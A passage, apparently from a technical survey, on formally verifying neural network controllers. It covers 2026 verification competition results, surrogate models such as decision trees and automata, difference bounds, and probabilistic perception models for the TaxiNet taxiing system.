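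These descriptions still introduce errors when a neuron may be on or off. If x lies between −1 and 1, a zonotope can over-approximate ReLU(x) as 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25d, where d is a new unknown between −1 and 1. Further errors come from simplifying the sets, which would otherwise gain unknowns at every step.

Splitting the starting range also helps. In the small example, splitting the range from 1 to 2 into four equal pieces is enough to prove two steps safe, even with separate bounds. But each added variable multiplies the number of pieces, as with the boxes in Boytsov's smart office, and a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) has 12 variables.

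*ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) describes a statistical alternative called GoTube. It builds a tube around the system's runs without carrying errors from one step to the next, so it can handle larger starting sets and longer periods, but the tube contains all the runs only with a chosen level of confidence.

### Proofs without a time limit

Following the reachable set for ten steps proves only what happens within those ten steps. In the small example, however, a single step is enough for a permanent guarantee. Every state between 0 and 2 leads to a state between 0 and 1, which is still in the original range, so the system can never leave that range and x never becomes negative. Engineers call such a set invariant.

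For larger systems, an engineer can train a second network to mark out an invariant set. The engineer then combines the physics, the controller and this second network into one network, and an open-loop tool can check a single step for all states. VNN-COMP 2026 included a benchmark of this kind, called cersyve, with 12 problems whose states had two to six variables. Three tools solved all 12, proving six properties and disproving the other six.

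In another benchmark, tools had to determine whether a simplified quadrotor always moves closer to a stable state, as measured by a function similar to energy. Two tools solved all 80 problems, and no other tool solved more than nine. The benchmark's physics model is itself a small network, trained to approximate the quadrotor's equations of motion. A proof about this model applies to those equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

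### The 2026 competition for closed loops

ARCH, a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems, holds a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify neural network controllers. In 2026, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware, though not every tool attempted all 12. The controllers were small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and six outputs to the physical system. They received the system's state as exact numbers, whereas verifying a controller that works from camera images would also require a model of perception.

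These are some of the results that Sasaki and colleagues report:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car keeps a safe distance | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s | proved, 0.1 s |
| airplane stays within limits | disproved, 6.8 s | disproved, 6.1 s | disproved, 1.9 s | no result |
| double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s | no result |
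| quadrotor reaches its altitude | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown | no result |
| cart balances a pole | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | unknown | no result | no result |
| spacecraft docks within a speed limit | unknown | no result | unknown | no result |

The tools agreed on the easy problems but differed widely on the harder ones. CORA was about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor but could not settle the double pendulum, which CROWN-Reach verified in about a minute. An engineer who gets "unknown" from one tool therefore has good reason to try another. Progress from 2025 was mostly in speed, and the set of solved problems hardly changed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

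Even the successful proofs cover narrow cases. In the car benchmark, the network has five layers of 20 neurons. The car starts at about 30 metres per second, between 79 and 100 metres behind another car, which suddenly slows down. The proof shows that the cars stay a safe distance apart for the next five seconds. The KeYmaera cruise control proof in the previous section covered any speed and any length of time, but it applied to a simple rule for accelerating and braking, not a trained network.

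The verification result can also depend on how the model times the network's reactions to the physical system. In the single pendulum benchmark, the controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its output in between. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the pendulum meets its requirement. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously, and it found a violation because the faster reactions made the pendulum miss its target range. An engineer therefore has to model the timing of the real controller, even if the delay seems negligible.

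### The same networks with two kinds of pilot

The aircraft benchmark, VerticalCAS, shows how much the result of closed-loop verification depends on the physical model. It has nine ReLU networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. Every second, one network issues an advisory to the pilot, such as not to descend or to climb faster, and that advisory determines which network is used next. The pilot is descending with another aircraft 129 to 133 feet below, and the gap must stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds.

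An advisory does not fix the pilot's response exactly. After "do not descend", the model allows an upward acceleration of g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. CORA analysed one version in which the pilot always chooses the middle value and another in which the pilot always chooses the value that brings the aircraft closest together. The last column below follows from the benchmark's equations of motion. It gives the smallest gap, starting from 129 feet, if the pilot pulls up with g/3 from the first second:

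| Initial descent | Mid-range response | Worst response | Smallest gap with the strongest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | proved | proved | 111.5 ft |
| 22.5 ft/s | proved | disproved | 105.5 ft |
| 25.5 ft/s | disproved | disproved | 99.5 ft |
| 28.5 ft/s | disproved | disproved | 91.8 ft |

The networks are identical in every row and column. At 22.5 feet per second, whether the system passes depends on how hard the pilot pulls up. Pulling up at once with 7g/24 keeps the gap at about 102.8 feet, while g/4 lets it shrink to about 97.7 feet. An engineer who verified only the mid-range acceleration, 7g/24, would approve a system that fails when the pilot pulls up slightly more gently.

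The last column explains the two lower rows. The model allows accelerations of at most g/3, so no advice could keep the gap above 100 feet from every starting position in these rows. Retraining the networks would not help, because the fault lies in the situation rather than the controller, as it did with the vent that could not meet a 15% limit. The system would have to issue its warning earlier, or the pilot would have to respond more strongly.

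Each run took CORA less than a quarter of a second. The benchmark's full requirement lets the pilot choose a different acceleration every second, but the runs cover only two fixed rules for choosing it.

### What "unknown" means

The docking benchmark has one of the larger controllers, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 68,000 weights and constants. A spacecraft approaches another and must obey a speed limit that gets stricter as the distance shrinks. The spacecraft obeyed the limit in CORA's simulations, but the computed reachable set grew so much over the 40 seconds that the result was "unknown", meaning that CORA found neither a proof nor a violation.

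Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting states also leave little room for error. The fastest has a speed of 0.396, and the limit at the closest starting distance is 0.403, so an over-approximation of 2% at that point would look like a violation. JuliaReach could prove the property after halving the range of starting velocities in both directions.

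Shrinking the starting set often changes a result from "unknown" to "proved", so it matters how much of the original set the proof covers. JuliaReach's docking proof covers a quarter of it. CORA proved the cart benchmark after reducing the ranges of all four variables to 40%, which leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original set. JuliaReach's quadrotor proof shrinks six ranges by a factor of 100 each, so it covers a trillionth of the original set. That proof shows that the controller works near one starting state, but it gives little assurance about a drone that may start anywhere in the original set.

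### Training a controller to be easier to verify

An engineer who can choose how to train the network can use a different method to get a different controller from the one ordinary training produces. The navigation benchmark includes two controllers for the same robot, which must avoid an obstacle and be in a goal area after six seconds. Both controllers are networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses one state at a time, produced the first. The training algorithm for the second used whole sets of nearby states and adjusted the weights according to the set of resulting actions.

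CORA took 411.6 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets, about 180 times faster. CROWN-Reach took 135 seconds for the ordinary controller, splitting the starting set into 640 pieces, and 22 seconds for the one trained on sets, using only 25 pieces. JuliaReach and immrax verified only the controller trained on sets. All four tools did better with that controller, though the size of the advantage varied. If nearby states lead to similar actions, the reachable set stays small and the tool needs fewer splits.

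Training for robustness can also make a network worse at its task. VNN-COMP 2026 included image classifiers trained so that small changes to an image's pixels would not change the answer. Ladner and colleagues give figures for two networks with the same design, trained on the same collection of images:

| Largest pixel change in training, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Correct answers on unchanged images | Correct answers proved to withstand such changes |
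|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Requiring robustness against larger changes lowered ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points. These figures come from image classifiers, so they don't show how much performance a robot would lose. A low-dimensional controller that already behaves smoothly may lose little. But an engineer should compare both how well the two controllers perform and how quickly a tool verifies them.

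### How large a network can be

Tools can do much more when they analyse a network without a physical system, as VNN-COMP 2026 shows. In its main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%). Three tools solved all 186 problems about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each problem. The tool in the original study took days on some of these problems and did not finish others.

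A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and constants), about 2,000 times as many as the docking controller has. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems about VGG16. Each problem was to determine whether small changes to a given image could change its classification, so each proof covers only images close to that one. α,β-CROWN solved only 123 of 200 problems about two small transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain more complicated operations than ReLU.

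Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result is harder to interpret because the benchmark's designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues warn that a tool could therefore report false proofs on this benchmark without being detected.

#### Errors in the tools

The tools can be wrong. In the main track, eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed at least once to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN and CORA had one such case each. Agate had the most, with 955, and its developer attributes this to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Vibecheck had none and came second overall, although Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code.

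Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, whereas the computer running a real network rounds its numbers. If a proof leaves only a tiny margin, rounding could erase it. In the long term, the organisers want to require proofs that a separate program can check, so that users don't have to trust the tool that found them.

#### The distance to language models

Tools have begun to analyse language models, but for much weaker properties. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the most likely next word from GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, stays the same when the numbers that represent the text inside the model change very slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 54% of 50 samples at first, and 40% after a larger safety factor eliminated unsound certificates. Each certificate covers one next word for one text, while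 a controller in a building would make thousands of decisions.

*BEAVER* (2025) describes a tool for models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The largest of these has about 500 times as many parameters as VGG16 and a million times as many as the docking controller. The tool can handle models this large because it ignores outputs whose probability is below a chosen tolerance and does not bound the model's response to a whole range of inputs, which the closed-loop tools have to do at every step.

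The number of possible inputs is also an obstacle. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or parts of words), so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible eight-token texts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a tool that can only query a model may have to try every text to prove that a property holds for all of them. The ranges of temperatures and speeds in this section contain infinitely many values, but a tool can process a whole range at once because the same formula applies to nearby values. A proof about a language model would need a similarly compact description of the texts it covers, such as a grammar.

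## Simpler models extracted from a learned controller

Closed-loop tools can handle controllers with up to about a thousand neurons, and even then they sometimes return "unknown". An engineer can instead build and verify a surrogate, a simpler model that makes nearly the same decisions as the network. Decision trees, automata and short programs have all served as surrogates. A proof about the surrogate applies to the system if the surrogate replaces the network. An engineer who keeps the network also has to know how far its decisions can differ from the surrogate's.

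### Decision trees trained on a network's choices

A decision tree picks an action by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the temperature below 19 degrees?". Each question is an internal node, and each leaf holds an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which trains a tree to copy a network. VIPER needs the network's action in any state and an estimate of the total reward that would follow each possible action. It works like this:

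1. The network controls the system for several runs, and VIPER records every state together with the network's action.
2. VIPER draws a training set from the records. The more reward the worst action in a state would cost, the more often it picks that state.
3. A standard algorithm fits a tree to the training set.
4. The tree controls the system for several runs. VIPER adds the states it reaches to the records, each with the action the network would have taken there.
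5. VIPER repeats steps 2 to 4 and finally keeps the best tree.

Step 4 is necessary because a tree that copies the network imperfectly drifts into states the network never visited, which the original records don't cover. The weighting in step 2 keeps the tree small. If the wrong heater setting loses 1 point of reward in a comfortable room and 50 points in a room where the pipes are about to freeze, VIPER picks the second room 50 times as often, so the tree's questions are concentrated where mistakes lose the most reward. For the Atari game Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of images, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while an older method without the weighting needed 7,967. VIPER's trees are still larger than necessary for their performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

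Bastani and colleagues used a simplified Pong for a proof, with a ball that bounces off three walls and a paddle that guards the fourth side. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. The tree and the ball's motion are both piecewise linear, so the team could write 40 steps of the game as one logical formula and pass it to Z3, an automatic solver. Even the slowest ball travels down and back up in 40 steps. If the paddle always returns the ball within that time, it can keep returning it forever.

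Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle may swing back and forth and miss it. The team repaired the tree by adding one node at the top, and Z3 then proved that the paddle never misses. Lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 units also fixed the problem. Each check took less than five seconds.

A footnote adds that the original network did not make this mistake, though it might make others. The proof about the repaired tree does not show that the network is free of faults.

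#### Longer proofs about trees

The same team proved that a three-node tree keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, but only for ten time steps and with a linear approximation of the motion. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, tried to verify six trees for 200 steps on the same task. All six trees had near-perfect average scores, and three came from VIPER. All six passed the first ten steps, but none passed all 200. One VIPER tree failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about one chance in 8,000 of including a start from which it fails.

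Trees suit this kind of analysis because each question compares one variable with a threshold. A question therefore cuts a box of possible states into two smaller boxes, and every box ends up at a leaf with a single action. The verifier moves each box forward with the equations of motion and repeats the process. If a box leaves the safe region, VESPA traces it back to an earlier region, starts half of the next training runs there, and then verifies the retrained tree.

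In one task, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 attempts, VESPA produced a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every permitted starting position. The same loop without the counterexamples succeeded in 46, so much of the success comes from repeated retraining and checking. The pole task was harder, and no tree passed all 200 steps. The average number of proven steps rose from 64 to at least 93, but the verifier usually ran out of memory, and the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. These proofs are about the tree that would run the system, so they require correct equations of motion but no comparison with a network.

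### Automata learned by asking questions

The trees for Pong and the pole respond only to the current state. A recurrent network also has a memory, a list of numbers that it updates with each input, so an automaton with a few states is a natural surrogate for the network. Dana Angluin's 1987 L* algorithm learns an automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the system accepts a particular sequence of inputs. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a sequence on which it is wrong.

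*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026), which deals with automata learned from robot movements, illustrates L* with a system that accepts a sequence if it contains an even number of a's and an even number of b's. The system accepts the empty sequence and rejects "a" and "b", so L* first proposes an automaton with two states. This automaton wrongly rejects "bb", and the counterexample reveals that "a" and "b" lead to different states, since adding a b helps only after "b". The next proposal wrongly accepts "aba", which separates off a fourth state:

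| Sequence so far | Add nothing | Add b | Add a |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject | reject |
| a | reject | reject | accept |
| b | reject | accept | reject |
| ab | reject | reject | reject |

All four rows differ, so the automaton needs at least four states, and four are enough.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) used a trained network to answer L*'s queries. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network. The team had to approximate equivalence queries, because nobody can compare the network with an automaton on infinitely many sequences. They sorted the network's memory contents into groups and treated each group as a state of a second, rough automaton. When this automaton disagreed with L*'s automaton about a sequence, the team ran the network on that sequence to see which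 was right. L* received the sequence as a counterexample if its automaton was wrong; otherwise, the program split a group that was too coarse.

The method recovered the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. It was also good at exposing networks that had learned the wrong rule. One network trained to recognise simple e-mail addresses classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly, but within seconds the method found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". However, the method failed to extract an accurate automaton from this network. After three minutes it had produced one with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training examples was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

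The counterexamples are always real, but finding none does not prove that the automata match the network. Weiss and colleagues point out that the network may still differ from both automata when the two agree.

Recent work uses automata that can handle more kinds of input and structure. The original method needs a finite alphabet, but a building's sensors report decimal numbers. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extracts automata that accept such inputs. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) uses tree automata, which, unlike ordinary automata, can describe brackets nested to any depth. Extracted automata are useful for verification because they can be much smaller than the controller. A controller that remembers ten readings of the three-state room can need 59,049 states, but if a four-state automaton describes its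 behaviour, the closed loop has at most 12 states.

### Short programs fitted to a policy

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali et al., 2018) replaces a network that drives a simulated racing car with a program of a few lines. An engineer first writes a sketch, which fixes the program's form and leaves gaps. The sketch for the car allows "if" conditions that switch between PID controllers, a standard type that reacts to the current error, its recent sum and its latest change. A search then fills the gaps by trying programs similar to the current one, adjusting their numbers, and keeping the one whose commands are closest to the network's. The new program drives a lap, the network gives the commands it would have used in the situations that came up, and the search continues until the program stops improving.

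The resulting rule for the accelerator uses two of the 29 sensors, engine speed and position on the track. With r for the current engine speed and r′ for the previous one, it is:

acceleration = 3.97(g − r) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79(r′ − r)

The target speed g is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. An error is the difference between g and a reading.

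The program was slower than the network. It took 61.6 seconds to lap an easy track, compared with the network's 54.3, and 159 seconds to lap a hard one, compared with 110. On four tracks not used to train either one, the program finished every time and the network always crashed. When the team left out the step in which the program drives and the network supplies corrections, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could complete a lap.

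Verma and colleagues proved that the acceleration command stays between −54.53 and 53.03 for normal sensor readings, and that it changes by less than 0.49 when the engine speed has been nearly constant. They concede that the bounds are of little use here, because the simulator cuts off extreme commands anyway. Both properties concern only the program, so without a model of the car, neither shows that the car stays on the track.

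*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) checks safety during the search for a program. If a candidate fails verification, the counterexample guides the choice of the next one. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that short optimal programs exist for a large class of grid worlds, but leaves algorithms for verifying them to future work.

### When the network stays in charge

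An owner may be unwilling to accept lap times 13% or 45% longer to get a proof. In that case the network keeps running the system, and the engineer needs a difference bound, a proven limit on how much the network's effect can differ from the surrogate's.

Suppose that under the surrogate the state x becomes 0.5x at each step, and that under the network the next state differs from this by at most 0.1. If |x| is at most b now, it is at most 0.5b + 0.1 after the next step. Starting from |x| ≤ 1, the bounds are:

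| Step | Surrogate | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.3 |
| long run | 0 | 0.2 |

With the network, |x| is at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ᵏ after k steps. The state therefore never leaves the range |x| ≤ 1, so the engineer has to prove the 0.1 bound only there. Unlike the surrogate, the network may never settle at zero, but it still meets a requirement that |x| stay below 0.35 from the third step on.

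This works because the surrogate halves earlier errors. If x doubled at each step instead, the bound after three steps would be 8.7, compared with the surrogate's 8, and the gap would keep growing. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) notes the general result that if the closed loop's motion changes only at a limited rate as the state changes, the distance between the two paths has a bound that depends on the size of the controller's error.

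Designers can also plan for the error in advance. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts from a trusted controller that plans ahead with a physical model, and trains a network to replace it. The designers make the original controller tolerate errors up to a chosen limit. If they can prove that the network's error stays within that limit, the original controller's safety guarantee also holds for the network.

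#### Why agreement on samples is not enough

The two-neuron heater from the previous section runs at power 2 below 19 degrees and 0 above 21, with a straight line in between. The rule u = (22 − x)/2 can serve as its surrogate for temperatures from 18 to 22. At 19 degrees the network gives 2 and the surrogate 1.5, but the two agree exactly at 18, 20 and 22 degrees, so a test at only those temperatures would miss the difference.

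A study of drones shows that larger samples leave the same kind of gap. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained decision trees to copy networks that steer five drones on a grid. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of 20,000 held-out cases. The model checker PRISM gave a collision probability of 0.3% for the trees, below the limit of 1%.

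To carry this result over to the networks, Farooq and Iqbal add up the chances of a disagreement at each step:

P(collision with network) ≤ P(collision with tree) + Hε

Here H is the number of steps, 200, and ε is the disagreement rate, 0.021. The bound is 4.2, which is useless for a probability, as they acknowledge. To get it below 1%, the simpler model and the controller would have to disagree in less than 0.005% of cases. Another drone was close in only 7% of the disagreements, but even if the rest could not cause a collision, the bound would still be about 30%.

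Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of them. This is good evidence that the networks meet the limit, but it does not depend on the trees.

The 0.3% figure for the trees is also partly an estimate, because the PRISM model replaces neighbouring drones with behaviour averaged from simulations. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal allow an error of 0.08 percentage points for each of the 21 pairs. That adds up to 1.68 percentage points, although they conclude that the total stays well below 1%. They expect that the collision figure for five drones would rise to about 0.8% if the model used a range for each learned probability, as Seshia and colleagues recommend.

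#### Proving a difference bound

For the heater, an exact bound is easy to compute. The network has three straight pieces, so its difference from the surrogate is largest at the end of a piece. Checking 18, 19, 21 and 22 degrees gives a maximum difference of 0.5. A large network has far too many pieces to check this way.

Samples can also yield a proof if the engineer knows each function's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the function can change. The heater's power changes by at most 1 per degree and the surrogate's by at most 0.5, so their difference changes by at most 1.5 per degree. With thirty evenly spaced samples, every temperature between 18 and 22 degrees is within 1/15 of a degree of a sample. The true maximum difference is therefore at most 0.1 above the largest sampled difference.

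At the same spacing, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The four variables of the cart and pole need 30⁴ = 810,000 samples, and the 12 variables of a quadrotor need about 5 × 10¹⁷. The same trade-off arises in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026), which checks safety certificates at selected points. Placing the points closer together allows smaller safety margins but requires more checks. *ReachNN* (2019) uses Lipschitz constants and sampling to replace a network with a polynomial plus an error bound, which a closed-loop tool can analyse directly. It was at least as accurate as competing tools, but slower.

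If the surrogate is itself a network, such as a compressed copy, verification tools can use its similarity to the original. Bounding the two outputs separately gives loose results. If both lie between 0 and 2, the bounds allow a difference as large as 2, even for identical networks. *ReluDiff* (2020) instead pairs each neuron with its counterpart and follows the differences from layer to layer. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) tightened these bounds, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves that the method is sound. Proving that two networks differ only slightly still takes a lot of computation. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021), one tool compared aircraft collision-avoidance networks with smaller copies and ran out of time on three of four pairs once the permitted difference was 0.05 or less.

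An engineer could compare a tree with a network leaf by leaf, since a tree has no neurons to pair. The 31-node Pong tree has 16 leaves, each a region with one action, and an open-loop tool can check whether the network picks that action throughout the region. The network will usually pick a different action near the edges, because its boundaries rarely run parallel to the axes. The engineer can let the model take either action in those strips, which turns the tree into an over-approximation of the network. The switching ranges in Henzinger's thermostat serve the same purpose. A drone's tree, with 1,801 leaves and up to 50 inputs, would require many more checks, and each would be much harder.

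### Proofs from a network's internal mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a network's weights carry out. If they succeed, a proof could follow the algorithm instead of the individual weights. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this approach on 151 very small transformers with about 8,300 weights each. Each one receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to name the largest.

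The team found a simple mechanism. A transformer's attention decides how much each input contributes to the output. In these models, attention grows about 3.4-fold each time a number increases by one, so the largest number dominates, and the model then copies it to the output. They wrote proofs that use this explanation to different degrees:

| What the proof checks | Proven accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
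|---|---|---|
| all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| fewer cases, with more reliance on the mechanism | 70.2% | 2 million |

The 95.3% proof relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average of its inputs. If no single smaller number can make the model answer wrongly, a mixture of them can't either, so it is enough to check three different numbers at a time. The proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

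The shortest proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation is not quite complete: each part of the model contains small irregularities that the mechanism does not account for. A proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way, although in practice they mostly cancel out. In one attempt, the assumed error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed nothing. Gross and colleagues see this as the main obstacle for larger models. Even GPT-2 has about 15,000 times as many parameters as the model they studied.

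A bound on average accuracy would also be weak evidence about a controller. If up to 4.7% of decisions may be wrong, adding up the risks as for the drones gives a total above 100% after 22 decisions. A closed loop needs a guarantee for every state it can reach. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to this by looking for a circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behaviour, and using network verifiers to prove that the circuit agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs. The circuit can then serve as a surrogate for the network within that region, though so far only for vision models.

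## Models of what the AI perceives

The controllers in the previous two sections mostly received the state of the physical system as exact numbers, such as a speed or a temperature. Many vehicles and robots have to estimate these numbers from camera images, and the estimates can be wrong. For example, an experimental Boeing system that guides airplanes along taxiways uses a neural network, TaxiNet, to estimate from a colour image how far the airplane is from the centre line and which way it is heading. A controller then steers using these estimates.

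### Why the camera has no formula

An engineer could in principle write out TaxiNet's 24 layers as an exact formula. But a proof about the airplane also needs a formula for the camera that covers every image it could take from every position. From two metres left of the centre line, the camera takes different images at noon, at dusk, in rain and with a dirty lens. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes characterising these images formally as impossible. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) argues that it makes no sense to prove anything mathematically about the camera, because engineers may not know all the conditions that affect an image, or how they affect it.

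Over-approximation doesn't help much here. Each TaxiNet image contains 216,000 numbers (360 × 200 pixels in three colours). A model that let all of them vary freely would include every real image of a given position, but also images of every other position. TaxiNet could then produce any estimate, and the airplane could steer anywhere.

Explicit modelling is possible when images change in simple ways. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, describe the changes as geometric transformations. This lets them bound the images that each state can produce and pass those bounds to tools that compute reachable sets. The description does not cover glare or snow, which are not geometric transformations.

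### From test images to probabilities

A perception abstraction leaves out the images. It maps each true state s to a probability for each state s′ that the AI may perceive:

α(s, s′) = probability that the AI perceives s′ when the true state is s

One table of probabilities then represents the camera, the weather and the network together. Its size depends on the number of states, not on the size of the network. Scatterbox's variable for the system's belief was an early version of this approach, but it used an assumed accuracy instead of measured errors.

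Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built such a table for TaxiNet:

1. They divided the airplane's position into five zones and its heading into three. "Straight" means within about 11.7 degrees of the centre line's direction, and "left" and "right" cover the angles from there to 35 degrees.
2. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images whose true positions and headings they knew.
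3. They counted how often TaxiNet gave each estimate for each true state. Engineers call the resulting table a confusion matrix.
4. They divided each count by the total for its row, which gives the probabilities in α.
5. They combined these probabilities with the controller's rules and a simple model of the airplane's motion. The result is a Markov chain, which PRISM can check.

This is the confusion matrix for the heading, with the probabilities in brackets:

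| True heading | Estimate "straight" | Estimate "left" | Estimate "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
| left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) |
| right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

### A wrong turn

The heading part of the model is small enough to work through by hand if we assume that the position estimate is always "centre" and ignore where the airplane really is. The controller then goes straight if the estimated heading is "straight", turns right if it is "left", and turns left if it is "right". A correct turn straightens the airplane. If the airplane already points right and turns further right, it passes 35 degrees, which counts as an error because the airplane would then be hard to manoeuvre.

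Suppose the airplane points right. With probability 0.516, TaxiNet's estimate is correct and the controller straightens the airplane. With probability 0.377, the estimate is "straight" and the heading stays as it is. With probability 0.107, the estimate is "left", so the controller turns right and causes the error. The same reasoning for the other two headings gives a Markov chain, which in PRISM's language looks like this:

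```
dtmc
module airplane
  h : [0..3] init 0; // 0 straight, 1 left, 2 right, 3 error
  [] h=0 -> 0.675:(h'=0) + 0.021:(h'=1) + 0.304:(h'=2);
  [] h=1 -> 0.957:(h'=0) + 0.043:(h'=1);
  [] h=2 -> 0.516:(h'=0) + 0.377:(h'=2) + 0.107:(h'=3);
  [] h=3 -> true;
endmodule
```

The probability of an error within ten steps, given by the query `P=? [ F<=10 h=3 ]`, is about 0.28, compared with 0.03 within two steps and 0.10 within four. A typical failure requires two wrong estimates. TaxiNet first classifies a straight heading as "left", so the controller turns right unnecessarily. TaxiNet then classifies the right heading as "left" too.

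TaxiNet's overall heading accuracy of 70% would not have revealed this. If it had estimated "straight" instead of "left" for those 211 images, its accuracy would be the same, but the airplane in this example would never turn past 35 degrees.

TaxiNet never classified a left heading as "right" in 2,101 images, so the matrix has a zero for this error and the model treats it as impossible. By the rule for trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the risk of an error, which account for the limited number of images. The computation finished within two hours for at most four steps, and only after they removed the transitions with a count of zero. Keeping those transitions made very little difference over three steps, the one case they could compare.

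### Separate models for bright and dark

A single confusion matrix averages over all the conditions in the data. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark and finds that the network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. In the dark images, the network classified a centred, straight airplane as heading left more often than it classified the airplane correctly.

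They built a separate perception abstraction for each condition. A scenario is one condition lasting a fixed time, here 20 steps. An error means that the airplane is more than 8 metres from the centre line or has turned more than 35 degrees. For each scenario and starting state, PRISM computes the probability of an error and the probability of ending in each of the other states. The risk over two scenarios is the risk in the first plus the risk in the second from each state, weighted by the probability that the airplane is in that state when the second begins.

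| Lighting over 40 steps | Risk, starting centred and straight | Risk, starting at the far right |
|---|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| one matrix for all images | 30.7% | 39.9% |

These worst cases assume that the airplane starts as stated with a probability of at least 90% and may otherwise start anywhere else. The risk calculated with the single matrix is about ten times the risk on a bright taxiway and little more than half the risk on a dark one. Using a single matrix amounts to choosing the lighting again at every step, whereas real darkness lasts from one step to the next.

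#### Any number of scenarios

An engineer often doesn't know in advance how the lighting will change. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a condition φ on the airplane's likely states with two properties. If φ holds at the start of any scenario, the risk during that scenario is at most ε, and φ holds again at the end for the airplanes that had no error. The risk over k scenarios is then at most

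1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

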